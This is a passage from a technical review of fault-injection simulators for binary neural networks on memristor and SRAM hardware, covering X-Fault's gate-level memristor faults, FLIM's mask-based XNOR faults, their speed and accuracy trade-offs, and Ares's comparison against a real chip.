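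Kvatinsky, Belousov and colleagues (2014) introduced MAGIC (memristor-aided logic), which writes the result to a separate output memristor. Its main gate is NOR, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. The controller first sets the output memristor to 1, then applies a pulse to the two input memristors, which are in parallel with each other and in series with the output. The output switches to 0 if its share of the voltage exceeds a threshold.

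In their circuit simulations, a memristor had a resistance of 1 kilo-ohm when on and 300 when off, and the threshold for switching off was 0.3 volts. A 1-volt pulse then starts like this:

| Inputs | Combined resistance of the inputs | Voltage across the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 150 kilo-ohms | 0.007 V | stays at 1 |
| 0 and 1 | about 1 kilo-ohm | 0.5 V | switches to 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 kilo-ohms | 0.67 V | switches to 0 |

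MAGIC also has single-step AND, OR and NAND gates, but Kvatinsky and colleagues found that only NOR and NOT fit into a crossbar. A NAND in a crossbar therefore takes several steps, and X-Fault's version uses five memristors and 12 cycles.

### One XNOR, step by step

An XNOR takes four memristors and six cycles in both families. One MAGIC sequence that fits these numbers has four NORs and two resets. Memristor A holds the input and B holds the weight, while C and D are work cells that the controller has already set to 1. Suppose the input is 0 and the weight is 1. They differ, so the result should be 0.

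| Step | Operation | A B C D, all healthy | A B C D, with D stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | C becomes A NOR B | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | D becomes A NOR C | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | Reset A to 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | A becomes B NOR C | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 5 | Reset C to 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 6 | C becomes A NOR D | 0 1 **0** 1 | 0 1 **1** 0 |

The result is in C. If D is stuck at 0, the result is wrong for this pair of inputs but right for the other three, where D should end up at 0 anyway. The other seven stuck-at faults (D stuck at 1, and A, B or C stuck at either value) each give a wrong result for two of the four input pairs. In total, 15 of the 32 combinations of fault and input pair give a wrong result, or 47%. X-Fault's figure for stuck-at faults in a MAGIC XNOR is 44%, so its sequence may differ slightly from this one.

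The errors also take different forms. If C is stuck, the gate returns the same bit whatever the inputs. If B is stuck, the gate behaves like a healthy one with a different weight. If A is stuck at 0, the gate behaves as if the input were always 0, but if A is stuck at 1, the gate always returns 0, because A also serves as a work cell from step 3 onwards. An injector that only overwrites XNOR results with a constant would reproduce four of the eight faults exactly, while one that inverts every result of a faulty gate would reproduce none.

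### The number of steps

A dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs needs 131,072 XNORs per image. Each XNOR takes six cycles, for a total of 786,432 gate steps, and the simulator has to update a memristor's state and check for faults after each step. Loading the inputs and reading out the results adds more accesses.

A real crossbar does much of this in parallel. One with 128 rows, computing one XNOR per row at a time, would finish the layer in 6,144 cycles. A simulator that handles the gates one by one lacks this parallelism. At an assumed speed of one million gate steps per second, the layer would take 0.8 seconds per image and 2.2 hours for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. A campaign with 3,000 fault patterns would take 273 days for this layer alone. Convolutional layers can take even longer, because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image.

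Gates on separate memristors are independent, so a program could compute many of them at once. But when several operations use the same memristor, and reading it can flip its state, the program has to simulate those operations in order.

### Five fault models

X-Fault assigns faults at random to a chosen share of all memristors, called the injection rate. Its five fault models all come from conventional memory testing, but two of their definitions are swapped relative to standard usage in that field. *Resistive-Open Defects in Embedded-SRAM Core Cells* (Dilillo, Girard and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions for conventional memory, and *Defects, Fault Modeling, and Test Development Framework for RRAMs* (Fieback, Medeiros and colleagues, 2022) uses "deceptive" in the same way for resistive memory.

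| Fault model | Definition in X-Fault | Definition in memory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at | The cell keeps one state permanently | The same |
| Read-destructive | Reading flips the cell and returns the correct value | Reading flips the cell and returns the wrong value |
| Deceptive read-destructive | Reading flips the cell and returns the wrong value | Reading flips the cell and returns the correct value |
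| Incorrect read | Reading returns the wrong value and leaves the cell unchanged | The same |
| Slow write | A write fails and the cell keeps its old state | A write runs out of time and leaves the cell between its two states |

The usual names make sense, since a deceptive fault returns the correct value and so hides the flip. The difference also matters for a neural network, because a value that the network reads only once is correct if the fault is deceptive and wrong if it is not. For example, if a cell holds 1 and flips at every read, three reads give 1, 0, 1 when each returns the value the cell held before flipping, and 0, 1, 0 when each returns the opposite value.

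Anyone comparing X-Fault's results with other work on memory faults should therefore swap these two labels, provided the program follows the paper's text. There is some evidence in the results that it does. Averaged over all gates, the fault labelled deceptive caused wrong outputs in 49% of cases under IMPLY and 47% under MAGIC, against 35% and 37% for the one labelled read-destructive. In the text, the fault labelled deceptive returns a wrong value immediately, which could well do more harm. But the order is reversed for some gates, including NOR in both families, so the mistake could also be in the text alone. The stuck-at and incorrect-read results are unaffected.

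### Faults in single gates

Before running a whole network, Staudigl and colleagues tested each gate separately. They ran it with all possible inputs and all initial states of its memristors, and counted how often a fault led to a wrong output. These are some of the averages over the fault types:

| Gate | Wrong outputs, IMPLY | Wrong outputs, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 31% | 30% |
| AND | 38% | 31% |
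| NAND | 34% | 45% |
| NOR | 37% | 36% |
| XNOR | 41% | 40% |

NAND has one of the largest differences, and the paper recommends the IMPLY version to designers. The IMPLY version is also much shorter, at three cycles against 12, so a fault has fewer chances to affect the result. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because MAGIC's AND takes nine cycles and is wrong in only 31% of cases, while its XOR takes three and is wrong in 46%, the worst result in the MAGIC family.

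XNOR matters most for a binary network, and the two families are practically equal on it. An XNOR gate with a faulty memristor is not much better than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. However, the percentages weight all inputs equally, and a real network may use some input combinations far more often than others.

These figures apply to gates that contain a fault, and the share of such gates is higher than the injection rate. With four memristors per XNOR gate and independent faults, an injection rate of 1% affects 3.9% of XNOR gates, 5% affects 18.5%, and 10% affects 34.4%. If 44% of the affected gates' results are wrong, a 10% injection rate makes about 15% of all XNOR results wrong. A 10% injection rate in X-Fault is therefore not comparable with a 10% rate in a simulator that counts faulty operations.

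### Faults in a whole network

The network experiment used an example model from the Larq library, trained on MNIST, and tested injection rates of up to 30%, with 20 runs for each setting. Under both IMPLY and MAGIC, accuracy fell sharply even at low injection rates, then levelled off at around 15%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

Slow-write faults under MAGIC, by contrast, reduced accuracy to about 20% at every injection rate tested. MAGIC does depend heavily on writes, since every gate first sets its output to 1 and may then have to switch it to 0, but it is still odd that adding more faulty cells made no difference. The lowest rate tested may already have been enough to ruin the network, or the model may exaggerate this fault. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

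Staudigl and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it used only part of the test set. It also covers just one network and one easy dataset, and they planned larger simulations with other models and data. In their later paper on FLIM, which processes MNIST images tens of thousands of times faster, they write that X-Fault is too slow to simulate larger models or datasets. For the speed comparison, they ran X-Fault on only five images and extrapolated to 10,000.

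So the experiment is decent evidence that a small binary network on this hardware tolerates only a few faulty memristors. It is weak evidence about exactly how many or which fault is worst in practice, and no evidence about larger networks.

### What two states leave out

X-Fault tracks where each fault is and when an operation uses it, which most application-level injectors cannot do. This detail does not guarantee that its faults are realistic. The paper reports no comparison with a circuit simulator or a real crossbar, and its two-state memristor model omits several effects that matter in these gates.

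X-Fault assumes that fault-free gates always work. But a MAGIC NOR can damage its own inputs unless switching a memristor on takes a higher voltage than switching it off. The simulations by Kvatinsky and colleagues met this condition comfortably, with thresholds of 1.5 volts for switching on and 0.3 volts for switching off. However, Hoffer, Rana and colleagues point out in *Experimental Demonstration of Memristor-Aided Logic (MAGIC) Using Valence Change Memory (VCM)* that many leading memristor technologies do not meet it. IMPLY has a related problem. When p is 1 and q is 0, each operation pushes q slightly towards 1, and enough repetitions can flip it.

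Fault-free memristors also vary. *Reliability of Computing-In-Memory Concepts Based on Memristive Arrays* (Wouters, Brackmann and colleagues, 2022) identifies this variation as a limit on the correctness of in-memory logic. X-Fault leaves this variation out of the baseline accuracy.

Resistance is also continuous. With the figures from the NOR example, suppose one input memristor is off and the other should be on but has drifted from 1 to 3 kilo-ohms. The drifted memristor is still a hundred times more conductive than an off device, and an ordinary memory read might well return 1. But in the gate, the output memristor receives only about 0.25 volts, which is below the threshold, so it fails to switch. A simulator that stores one bit per memristor cannot represent a cell that reads as 1 but acts as 0 in a gate.

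### Device-aware fault models

Fieback and colleagues argue that the conventional way of deriving memory faults misses real defects in resistive memory. Test engineers usually model a defect by adding a resistor to the circuit, for example between two wires that should not touch. This works for bad connections but not for defects inside the memristor, whose resistance changes with the applied voltages.

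The main example comes from the last step of production, when a high voltage forms a conductive filament through the memristor's oxide layer. If the current is too high, the filament becomes too wide and the resistance too low, which is an over-forming defect. If the current is too low, the filament may hardly form at all.

Device-aware modelling starts from the physics of such a defect. Fieback and colleagues fitted equations to published measurements of how the forming current affects resistance, and used the equations to adjust the filament's width and the length of its gap. They put the adjusted memristor into a circuit simulation of a small memory, ran sequences of up to three reads and writes, and recorded the resulting faults. In X-Fault, the user instead chooses the faults from a list.

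To describe the results, they needed five resistance ranges instead of two states: the normal ranges for 0 and 1, an undefined range between them, and an extreme range at each end. These ranges allow 52 possible faults in a single cell after at most one operation. A simulator like X-Fault can represent only the 12 that keep to the two normal states and give a definite output.

For the over-forming defect, the closest conventional counterpart to the device-aware model is a resistor that bridges two points in the cell. The resistor model reproduced 16 of the faults that the device-aware model predicts and missed 36. It also produced 87 faults that the device-aware model does not predict for this defect. Most of the over-forming faults left a cell outside its normal ranges, where ordinary reads and writes may not reveal the problem.

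This criticism applies only partly to X-Fault. Fieback and colleagues compared ways of deriving faults from defects, a step X-Fault skips. They compared two simulations, one of them fitted to measurements, so "realistic" here means realistic according to the better model. They also studied a memory, in which a cell with too low a resistance still reads as 1 and may do no harm.

Such a cell can make a logic gate give wrong outputs. Suppose the NOR gate's output memristor is over-formed, so that its on-resistance is 0.3 kilo-ohms instead of 1, but its switching threshold is unchanged. If only one input is 1, the output memristor receives just 0.23 volts and wrongly stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, it receives 0.375 volts and correctly switches to 0. The gate is therefore wrong for two of the four input pairs, a pattern that matches none of X-Fault's five fault models. A stuck-at-1 output,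 for instance, would also be wrong when both inputs are 1.

X-Fault already keeps a separate record for each memristor, so it could be made more accurate by storing one of the five resistance ranges there instead of a bit. A circuit simulator would have to work out the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations for a three-memristor NOR gate once, and X-Fault could then look up the result at each step. This would still be approximate, since two resistances in the same range can have different effects. The X-Fault paper lists memristor-specific faults as planned work.

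Measurements on real devices would be a stronger check. *Towards trustworthy neuromorphic computing* (Staudigl, 2025) presents the NeuroBreakoutBoard, a measurement platform that can run in-memory operations on real memristor crossbars. Running the same XNOR on the board and in X-Fault would show how often a healthy gate fails and which of the five modeled faults occur in practice.

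## FLIM: moving memristor faults up to the network's operations

X-Fault is slow because it simulates every memristor, although the network uses only the results of the XNOR operations. FLIM (short for "faulty logic-in-memory"), a 2023 follow-up by Staudigl and colleagues, is faster because it leaves the arithmetic to ordinary neural-network software and corrupts some of the results. It is an application-level injector that doesn't model memristors, voltages or gate sequences, and assumes only that the hardware can compute XNOR.

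### Building and applying the masks

FLIM has two parts. A fault generator, written in plain Python, decides in advance where the faults are. A fault injector inside TensorFlow and Larq then applies them while the network runs. The whole process has four steps:

1. The generator creates a mask, which is a two-dimensional array of zeros, and sets a random selection of elements to 1. The injection rate determines how many.
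2. It assigns masks to the convolutional and dense layers. To do so, it works out how many XNORs the crossbars can compute in parallel, at four memristors per XNOR, and how many the network needs.
3. It flattens the masks into one-dimensional vectors and stores them in a binary file, labelled with the layer and the type of fault.
4. During inference, each layer first runs its ordinary convolution without any faults. The injector adjusts the vectors' length to the batch size and input dimensions, and applies them to the output.

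One of the paper's experiments uses a 40×10 crossbar for each layer. If those dimensions count memristors, the crossbar holds 400, enough for 100 XNORs at a time. The dense layer from the X-Fault example, with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, needs 131,072 XNORs per image, so this crossbar would need about 1,311 rounds. A single broken gate would be used in every round, so its fault would recur throughout the layer.

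The first three steps happen before the simulation starts. A campaign with 100 random fault placements needs 100 sets of vectors, and each set can be reused for any number of images because it does not depend on the dataset. X-Fault instead checks for faults at every crossbar access.

FLIM builds all its fault types from the same kind of mask:

| Fault type | How FLIM represents it |
|---|---|
| Bit flip | Randomly chosen elements of the mask are 1 |
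| Stuck-at | A separate mask of the same form marks the stuck elements |
| Faulty row or column | Every element in that row or column is 1 |
| Dynamic fault | Several bit-flip masks take turns, so that the fault appears only at every n-th XNOR |

### One wrong XNOR or one wrong output

The paper describes FLIM in general terms as injecting faults "on the XNOR operation level", but its detailed description places the injection later. There, the convolution first produces a correct feature map, the array of a layer's outputs, and the injector then applies the masks to this map with another XNOR. The faults therefore enter the finished output, after the software has added up the individual XNOR results. The body of the paper links to no code that could confirm this, but the detailed description is explicit.

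The mask can't work exactly as written, though, because it marks a fault with 1, and XNOR with 1 leaves a bit unchanged while XNOR with 0 inverts it. FLIM presumably converts the mask first, for example to −1 for a faulty element and +1 for a healthy one. With values of −1 and +1, XNOR is multiplication, so a faulty output S becomes −S.

A single wrong XNOR has a different effect, since it changes the sum by 2. For a filter with nine inputs, the results compare like this:

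| Correct sum | Sum with one wrong XNOR | Inverted output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 or 9 | −7 |
| 3 | 1 or 5 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 or 3 | −1 |

If the next layer receives only the sign, inverting the output gives the wrong sign in every row. A single XNOR error can change the sign only when the sum is 1, and then only if it turns one of the five matches into a mismatch. The difference between the two faults grows with the number of inputs. A sum of 40 over 1,024 inputs turns negative only when errors that turn matches into mismatches outnumber the opposite errors by at least 21.

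It would be easy to conclude that FLIM exaggerates the damage, but an output also depends on many XNORs. At an error rate of 10%, about 102 of the 1,024 results are wrong. Suppose the errors are independent, the threshold is zero, and the correct sums are spread as if each term were a coin toss. The normal approximation then gives these chances of a wrong output bit:

| Correct sum | 1% of XNORs wrong | 10% of XNORs wrong | 10% of outputs inverted |
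|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 41% | 10% |
| 40 | practically 0 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 10% |
| Average over all sums | 6% | 20% | 10% |

At the same nominal rate, faulty XNORs therefore produce more wrong bits on average than inverted outputs do, but almost all of these errors occur where the sum is close to the threshold. Inverted outputs are spread evenly across all sums, including those that no realistic number of gate faults would reverse. A trained network may have more sums far from the threshold than random bits would give, in which case faulty XNORs would produce fewer wrong bits on average. FLIM's accuracy curves could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for faulty gates, depending on the network.

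In real networks, a neuron outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a learned threshold T, as *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) describes. With T = 30, sums of 40 and 38 both give 1, but inverting 40 to −40 gives 0. A sum of 20 gives 0 both before and after inversion, so the threshold masks the fault.

In the last layer, the sums are the class scores, and the network picks the class with the highest one. If the highest score is 60, inverting it gives −60, which almost certainly changes the answer. Inverting another class's score of −80 gives 80, which also changes the answer. Errors in a tenth of the XNORs would instead shrink all the scores by about a fifth and add some noise, but their order might well stay the same.

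### A closer model at little extra cost

Fast simulation does not require inverting whole outputs. In a dense layer, if F is the set of inputs whose XNORs are faulty for a given output, and each fault inverts the result, the faulty sum is

S′ = S − 2·Σ_{i in F} x_i·w_i

where x_i and w_i are the inputs and weights, each +1 or −1. The correction is another weighted sum over the faulty positions only, so it costs at most a second pass through the layer. The simulation would take roughly twice as long, which hardly matters next to a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. Stuck XNOR results are just as easy, since the program can subtract the correct products and add the stuck values.

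Flipping the weight is an even simpler way to get the same sum. Changing w_i from +1 to −1 inverts every product that uses it, so the ordinary convolution then computes the faulty sum. This is exact if the faulty gate always handles that weight. In a convolutional layer, several gates may share the work for one weight, and flipping it would then simulate a fault in all of them.

*Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2019) finds that errors in the weights can shift a neuron's average count of ones, an effect that inverted outputs do not reproduce. The shift was significant in the first layer on MNIST but much smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, probably because most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so a flipped weight pushes the sum in the same direction for nearly every image. The assumption of independent errors in the table above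 is therefore least reliable for the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, the dataset used in FLIM's layer experiments.

### The speed claim

Staudigl and colleagues timed FLIM running a binary version of LeNet, a small image classifier, on all 10,000 MNIST test images. FLIM was 29,375 times faster than X-Fault when it ran on an eight-core desktop processor and 66,754 times faster when it used a graphics card. At the graphics card's speed, work that takes FLIM an hour would take X-Fault about 7.6 years.

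The years-long time for X-Fault is extrapolated from the five-image run mentioned earlier, whereas FLIM ran the complete test set 50 times. X-Fault's time per image should be fairly constant, because every image of the same size needs the same gate operations. But if the five-image run included one-time work, such as placing the weights, the estimate counts that work 2,000 times. Even if one-time work took half of the measured time, FLIM would still be about 15,000 times faster on the processor.

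The paper's abstract applies the larger figure to a single image, but the measurement is an average over a large set of images. That average is the relevant number for a fault-injection campaign. The advantage for a single image is probably smaller, because one image alone would leave most of the graphics card idle.

The timing runs had no active faults, though FLIM still carried out its mapping. Injecting faults would probably slow FLIM only slightly, since applying a mask takes about one operation per output, while computing an output with 1,024 inputs takes 1,024 multiplications and additions. Active faults could also slow X-Fault, because it has to work out their effects during the run, and this would increase FLIM's advantage.

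### Where the factor comes from

X-Fault simulates six gate steps for each XNOR, while FLIM needs one multiply-accumulate operation, counted here as one step. If each step took the same time in both programs, FLIM would be only six times faster. The difference in step count therefore leaves a factor of roughly 4,900 in FLIM's speedup on the processor unexplained.

Part of the difference comes from the work within each step. X-Fault has to track pulses, check for faults and update states, and a multiply-accumulate operation in TensorFlow involves none of this.

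The rest is probably due to parallelism. FLIM's operations do not change any stored state, so the software can run them in any order and many at a time. TensorFlow's convolution routines take full advantage of this. X-Fault, by contrast, has to simulate the operations on each memristor in order.

The graphics card speeds up the simulation by a further factor of only about 2.3. LeNet is tiny by current standards, and larger networks could benefit more.

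### What the speed made possible

The LeNet in the layer experiments has three convolutional and two dense layers. Without faults, it classifies 97.62% of the test images correctly. Staudigl and colleagues injected faults into one layer at a time, which they had not done in X-Fault's preliminary experiment.

Stuck-at faults did more harm than bit flips in every layer, and harmed almost all layers about equally. The effect of bit flips depended on the layer's depth, and convolutional layers appeared more sensitive than dense ones. In LeNet, however, all the convolutional layers come before the dense ones, so the experiment cannot show whether this difference comes from a layer's type or its position.

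With dynamic faults, accuracy returned to about its original level when the fault appeared only at every fourth XNOR operation. Such a fault causes a quarter as many errors as one that is always present, so the recovery may be due more to the smaller number of errors than to their timing.

Faulty columns did more harm than faulty rows, which the paper attributes to the column-wise parallelism of the XNORs. A simpler explanation would be that each column contains more elements than each row. In a crossbar with 40 rows and 10 columns, a column has 40 elements (10% of the total) and a row has 10 (2.5%). Comparing one faulty column with four faulty rows would show whether direction itself matters.

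Accuracy fell almost linearly with the number of faulty lines in the last dense layer. This is roughly what we would expect if FLIM inverts finished class scores, since the chance of inverting the winning score grows in proportion to the number of inverted scores. The pattern is consistent with the detailed description of the masks but does not prove that the description is correct.

The largest experiment covers nine binary networks for ImageNet, again with 100 runs per setting. Their fault-free accuracies range from 36.3% for BinaryAlexNet to 65.0% for RealToBinaryNet and BinaryDenseNet45. BinaryDenseNet45 needs 6.67 billion multiply-accumulate operations per image, and 96.34% of the network is binary. If that share refers to operations, one image requires about 6.4 billion XNORs, or 39 billion gate steps. A device-level simulator running at the million steps per second assumed earlier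 would take almost 11 hours per image.

Two of the nine networks are not strictly binary. Bi-Real Net uses shortcuts to pass real numbers around its binary convolutions, and XNOR-Net multiplies its binary weights by a scale factor. FLIM needed a slightly adjusted bit-flip mask for both.

### Why stuck-at faults came out worse

Stuck-at faults also did more harm than bit flips on ImageNet. Staudigl and colleagues call this expected, but it is less obvious than that suggests. Although permanent faults are usually worse than transient ones because they last, FLIM's ordinary bit-flip mask also stays in place for the whole run. Inverting a result always makes it wrong, whereas a stuck result is wrong only about half the time, when the correct value differs from the stuck one.

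Stuck results can still do more harm than inverted ones if they all stick at the same value. Suppose 102 of 1,024 XNORs are stuck at 1. About 51 of them are wrong, and each raises the sum by 2, for a total shift of about +102. The sum of 1,024 coin tosses, each scored +1 or -1, typically lies within about 32 of zero, so nearly every neuron would output 1 whatever the image. If the same 102 XNORs were inverted instead, about half of the errors would raise the sum and half would lower it, for a typical net change of only about 20.

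Either this or the way FLIM holds a finished output constant may explain the result. An XNOR with a mask can keep or invert a value but cannot hold it constant, so stuck-at faults need some other operation. The paper does not specify that operation or the stuck value. If half the elements were stuck at each value, the shifts would mostly cancel and the ranking might reverse. The finding is therefore better evidence about FLIM's two fault models than about permanent and transient faults in real memristors.

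### What the masks leave out

FLIM does not model a specific gate family, but this matters less for binary networks than one might expect. In the X-Fault tests by Staudigl and colleagues, the IMPLY and MAGIC versions of XNOR had the same share of wrong outputs for four of the five fault models, including 44% for stuck-at faults and 50% for incorrect reads. The omission also makes FLIM more general. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (Neuner, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews logic built from resistive, phase-change and magnetic memories, whose physics have little in common. FLIM's masks could represent faulty XNORs in any of them by changing the fault rates and, where the gates differ, the number of devices per XNOR.

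A more serious simplification is that a bit-flip mask makes a faulty gate's result wrong every time. In the same X-Fault figures, a gate with one faulty memristor is wrong in roughly half of cases, depending on the inputs. In the step-by-step MAGIC example, a work cell stuck at 0 spoiled the result for only one of the four input pairs, which a mask that ignores the inputs cannot reproduce.

FLIM also has no intermediate states, so an error in one operation cannot carry over to the next through a memristor. In X-Fault, a read can flip the cell that holds a weight, and later operations use the wrong weight until another access changes it back. A dynamic mask with n = 2 makes every second result wrong, which resembles a cell that flips at every read. But the mask follows a fixed count, while the real sequence of errors depends on which operations read the cell and when the controller rewrites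 it.

Slow writes are even harder to model because a failed write causes no error if the cell already holds the right value, so the error depends on both the previous operation and the current one. FLIM doesn't track the previous state, so it can't help explain X-Fault's odd slow-write results under MAGIC.

### The check against X-Fault

Staudigl and colleagues checked FLIM in two ways. They ran it without faults and compared its results with those of unmodified Larq, which shows whether the added code itself changes the network's results. They also used X-Fault to verify the distribution and mapping of the faults.

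Neither check measures the size of a fault's effect. The paper gives no figures for the agreement and does not compare the two simulators' accuracy with faults active. It states that FLIM trades simulation accuracy for speed but does not quantify the loss.

With a manageable amount of computation, the researchers could compare the two simulators directly by running both on the same five images with the same damaged crossbar. Five images are too few to measure classification accuracy, but each produces thousands of sums inside LeNet that could be compared one by one. Changes of 2 in X-Fault and reversed signs in FLIM would be easy to see. Repeating the test at several injection rates would also show which FLIM rate best matches a given share of faulty memristors.

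### Converting a device rate into a FLIM rate

FLIM takes the injection rate as an input and cannot predict it. A curve of accuracy against injection rate says how a chip would perform only if one also knows the chip's fault rate, in the units that FLIM uses. Suppose measurements show that 1% of memristors are stuck. With four memristors per XNOR, X-Fault's 44% for stuck-at faults and the coin-toss assumption from above, the rate changes like this:

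| Unit | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Memristors | 1% |
| XNOR gates with at least one stuck memristor | 3.9% |
| XNOR results that are wrong | 1.7% |
| Output bits that are wrong, on average | about 8% |

The rate to enter in FLIM could therefore be anything from 1% to 8%, depending on what each mask element represents. The 8% figure is the roughest because it treats the errors as independent and the sums as random. For inverted outputs, it is still the closest match, and entering the device rate unchanged would make the chip look far too reliable.

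### Measured fault rates

The device rate has to come from real hardware. In *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars*, Pelke, Staudigl and colleagues (2024) present a controller that lets the NeuroBreakoutBoard, the group's measurement board, test crossbars for hours without supervision. They tried it on a 12×7 crossbar of hafnium-oxide memristors.

One experiment examined read disturb, in which reading a cell unintentionally changes its state. The controller switched a cell to low resistance, read it 100 times, switched it to high resistance and read it another 100 times. It repeated this 50 times at each of ten read voltages, for a total of 1,000 writes and 100,000 reads per cell. In some cells, the high-resistance state was unstable and changed to low resistance after fewer than ten reads. The polarity of the read voltage made a large difference. In one unstable cell,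 the two states overlapped after only ten reads at positive voltages but remained distinguishable after 50 reads at negative voltages.

These measurements could supply a bit-flip rate, provided that it is stated with the read voltage and the number of reads since the last write. A single rate for the whole chip would leave out both, as well as the differences between cells, some of which were stable while others failed almost at once.

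Cells also wear out. Pelke and colleagues found that some lasted only about 100 cycles, while others still had a stable high-resistance state after 10,000. In this type of memristor, wear makes the high resistance drift towards the low one until the controller can no longer program the cell. A worn cell is therefore usually stuck at low resistance, which represents 1 in X-Fault's logic gates. The direction matters when choosing a fault model because faults in one direction can shift a sum much more than mixed faults. However, the stuck bit passes through the gate before it affects the sum, so a device stuck at 1 does not necessarily leave the XNOR output stuck at 1.

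The number of cycles also depends on the workload. In stateful logic, which stores both inputs and results as resistances, computing an XNOR involves writing to memristors. If each XNOR takes a memristor through one cycle, each memristor in the 100-gate crossbar from the earlier example goes through 1,311 cycles per image. A memristor that lasts a million cycles would then fail after about 760 images. With a separate gate for every XNOR in the layer, it would last a million images. Two chips of the same age and with the same type of memristor can therefore have very different stuck-at rates.

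*Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* gives a million cycles as a realistic endurance for commercial products, compared with academic claims of up to 10¹⁵ cycles, which are based on single devices. The weakest cells in a large memory determine when faults start to appear, and testing one good device doesn't measure how long those cells last.

The 12×7 crossbar, with 84 cells, has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Even if none of its cells had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cells without a failure, preferably from several chips. The published tests demonstrated the platform and were not meant to estimate a failure rate for simulators, though the automation makes larger tests practical.

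The group's later paper, *The show must go on* (2025), extends the platform to computation inside the crossbar. The board's relative measurement error is below 2%. Researchers could use the platform to run XNORs on a real crossbar and count wrong results directly. They could then skip the first two conversions in the table, because they would not need to know how many memristors are faulty or how a fault passes through the gate.

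Another option is to calculate the rate from a model of the device. *Reliable Binarized Neural Networks on Unreliable Beyond Von-Neumann Architecture* does this for XNOR gates made of ferroelectric transistors, a different non-volatile technology. The error probability depends on how fast the gate runs, so a designer can accept more errors in exchange for speed and train the network to tolerate them.

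Simulation can also be done first, to set a target for the hardware. Pelke and colleagues used CIM-Explorer to look for the largest device variation that reduced a network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. For BinaryDenseNet37 on CIFAR-100, the current of a low-resistance cell could vary with a standard deviation of 8 microamperes around a mean of 30. FLIM's curves could be used to set a maximum fault rate in the same way, once its units are clear.

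Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Biologically Plausible Implementation of Binarized Neural Networks*, built another design, a memory with 2,048 memristors that stores each weight in a pair of them, and measured how often a bit came out wrong. They then simulated how many such errors binary networks tolerate on tasks including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks tolerated enough errors for the memory to use weaker programming pulses, which take less than five picojoules per bit and let the devices last for billions of cycles. The circuit that reads a weight also computes the XNOR, so a wrong weight bit inverts exactly one term of the sum, and the simulation can use the measured error rate directly.

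## Ares: application-level injection checked against a real chip

Using an error rate measured on hardware makes a simulation more realistic, but it doesn't show that the simulated accuracy is right. Checking the accuracy requires running the same network on a faulty chip and in the simulator. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for Ares, an application-level injector. Ares simulates conventional digital hardware, so its faults are flipped bits in ordinary memory, not failed memristors.

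### Injecting before or during a run

Ares extends Keras, a Python library for neural networks. It first runs a network in floating point to get a baseline, then converts the numbers to fixed point, using as few bits as possible without losing accuracy. The user chooses which numbers to damage and sets a bit error rate, the share of stored bits that are wrong. Ares then picks the faulty bits uniformly at random.

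Weights are known before the network runs, so Ares flips bits in the saved weights and loads the damaged network like any other. This static injection adds nothing to the run time.

Activations exist only once the network has received an input, so Ares has to inject faults into them during the run. This dynamic injection uses tensor operations, which apply the same step to every number in an array and can run on a graphics card along with the rest of the network. The worst-case slowdown was less than 3.5 times. Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, also carry a hidden state from one time step to the next, and Ares injects faults into that state between updates.

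"Static" and "dynamic" describe when the software inserts the fault, not how long the fault lasts, although Reagen and colleagues also use "static" for faults that persist in the hardware.

The Ares paper contrasts Ares with dynamic instrumentation tools, which add code around a program's machine instructions as it runs, and cites slowdowns of up to 488 times for these tools. A campaign that takes an hour at normal speed would take up to 3.5 hours with dynamic injection in Ares, but about 20 days at the cited maximum. The two figures do not come from a side-by-side test, and the 488 applies to individual GPU routines. Instrumentation remains in use because it can also corrupt registers whose contents never appear as numbers in the network software. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), for instance, extends NVBitFI, an instrumentation tool for GPUs.

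### The comparison with silicon

The test chip was a neural-network accelerator that stored its weights in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. Lowering the memory's supply voltage makes some of its cells fail, and counters on the chip record how many bits are wrong. Reagen and colleagues used a three-layer, fully connected MNIST network with 256 neurons per layer. They ran the whole test set on the chip at several voltages and noted the bit error rate at each voltage. They then flipped the same share of weight bits at random in Ares and ran the test set again.

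The two curves of classification error differed by 12% on average. The paper does not define this figure, but it must be a relative difference, because the plotted errors only go up to about 15%. If the chip misclassified 5% of the images, Ares would typically give about 4.4% or 5.6%. The abstract describes Ares as validated "within 12%" of real hardware, but 12% is an average, so the difference could be larger at some voltages.

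The experiment tests whether the number of wrong bits is enough to predict the accuracy, without knowing which bits they are. It might not have been, because low voltage affects the weakest cells first, and those could have been concentrated in one part of the memory. For this chip, scattering the errors at random worked reasonably well. The error rate came from the chip, so the experiment does not test whether a simulator can predict how many bits fail at a given voltage.

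The large number of errors probably helped the simulation match the chip. The plotted error rates run from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. A network of this size has roughly 270,000 weights, so at 8 bits per weight, about 20 to 2,000 bits would be wrong at once, and many differences in position would average out. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate for single bit flips, which most of the sampling methods described earlier inject.

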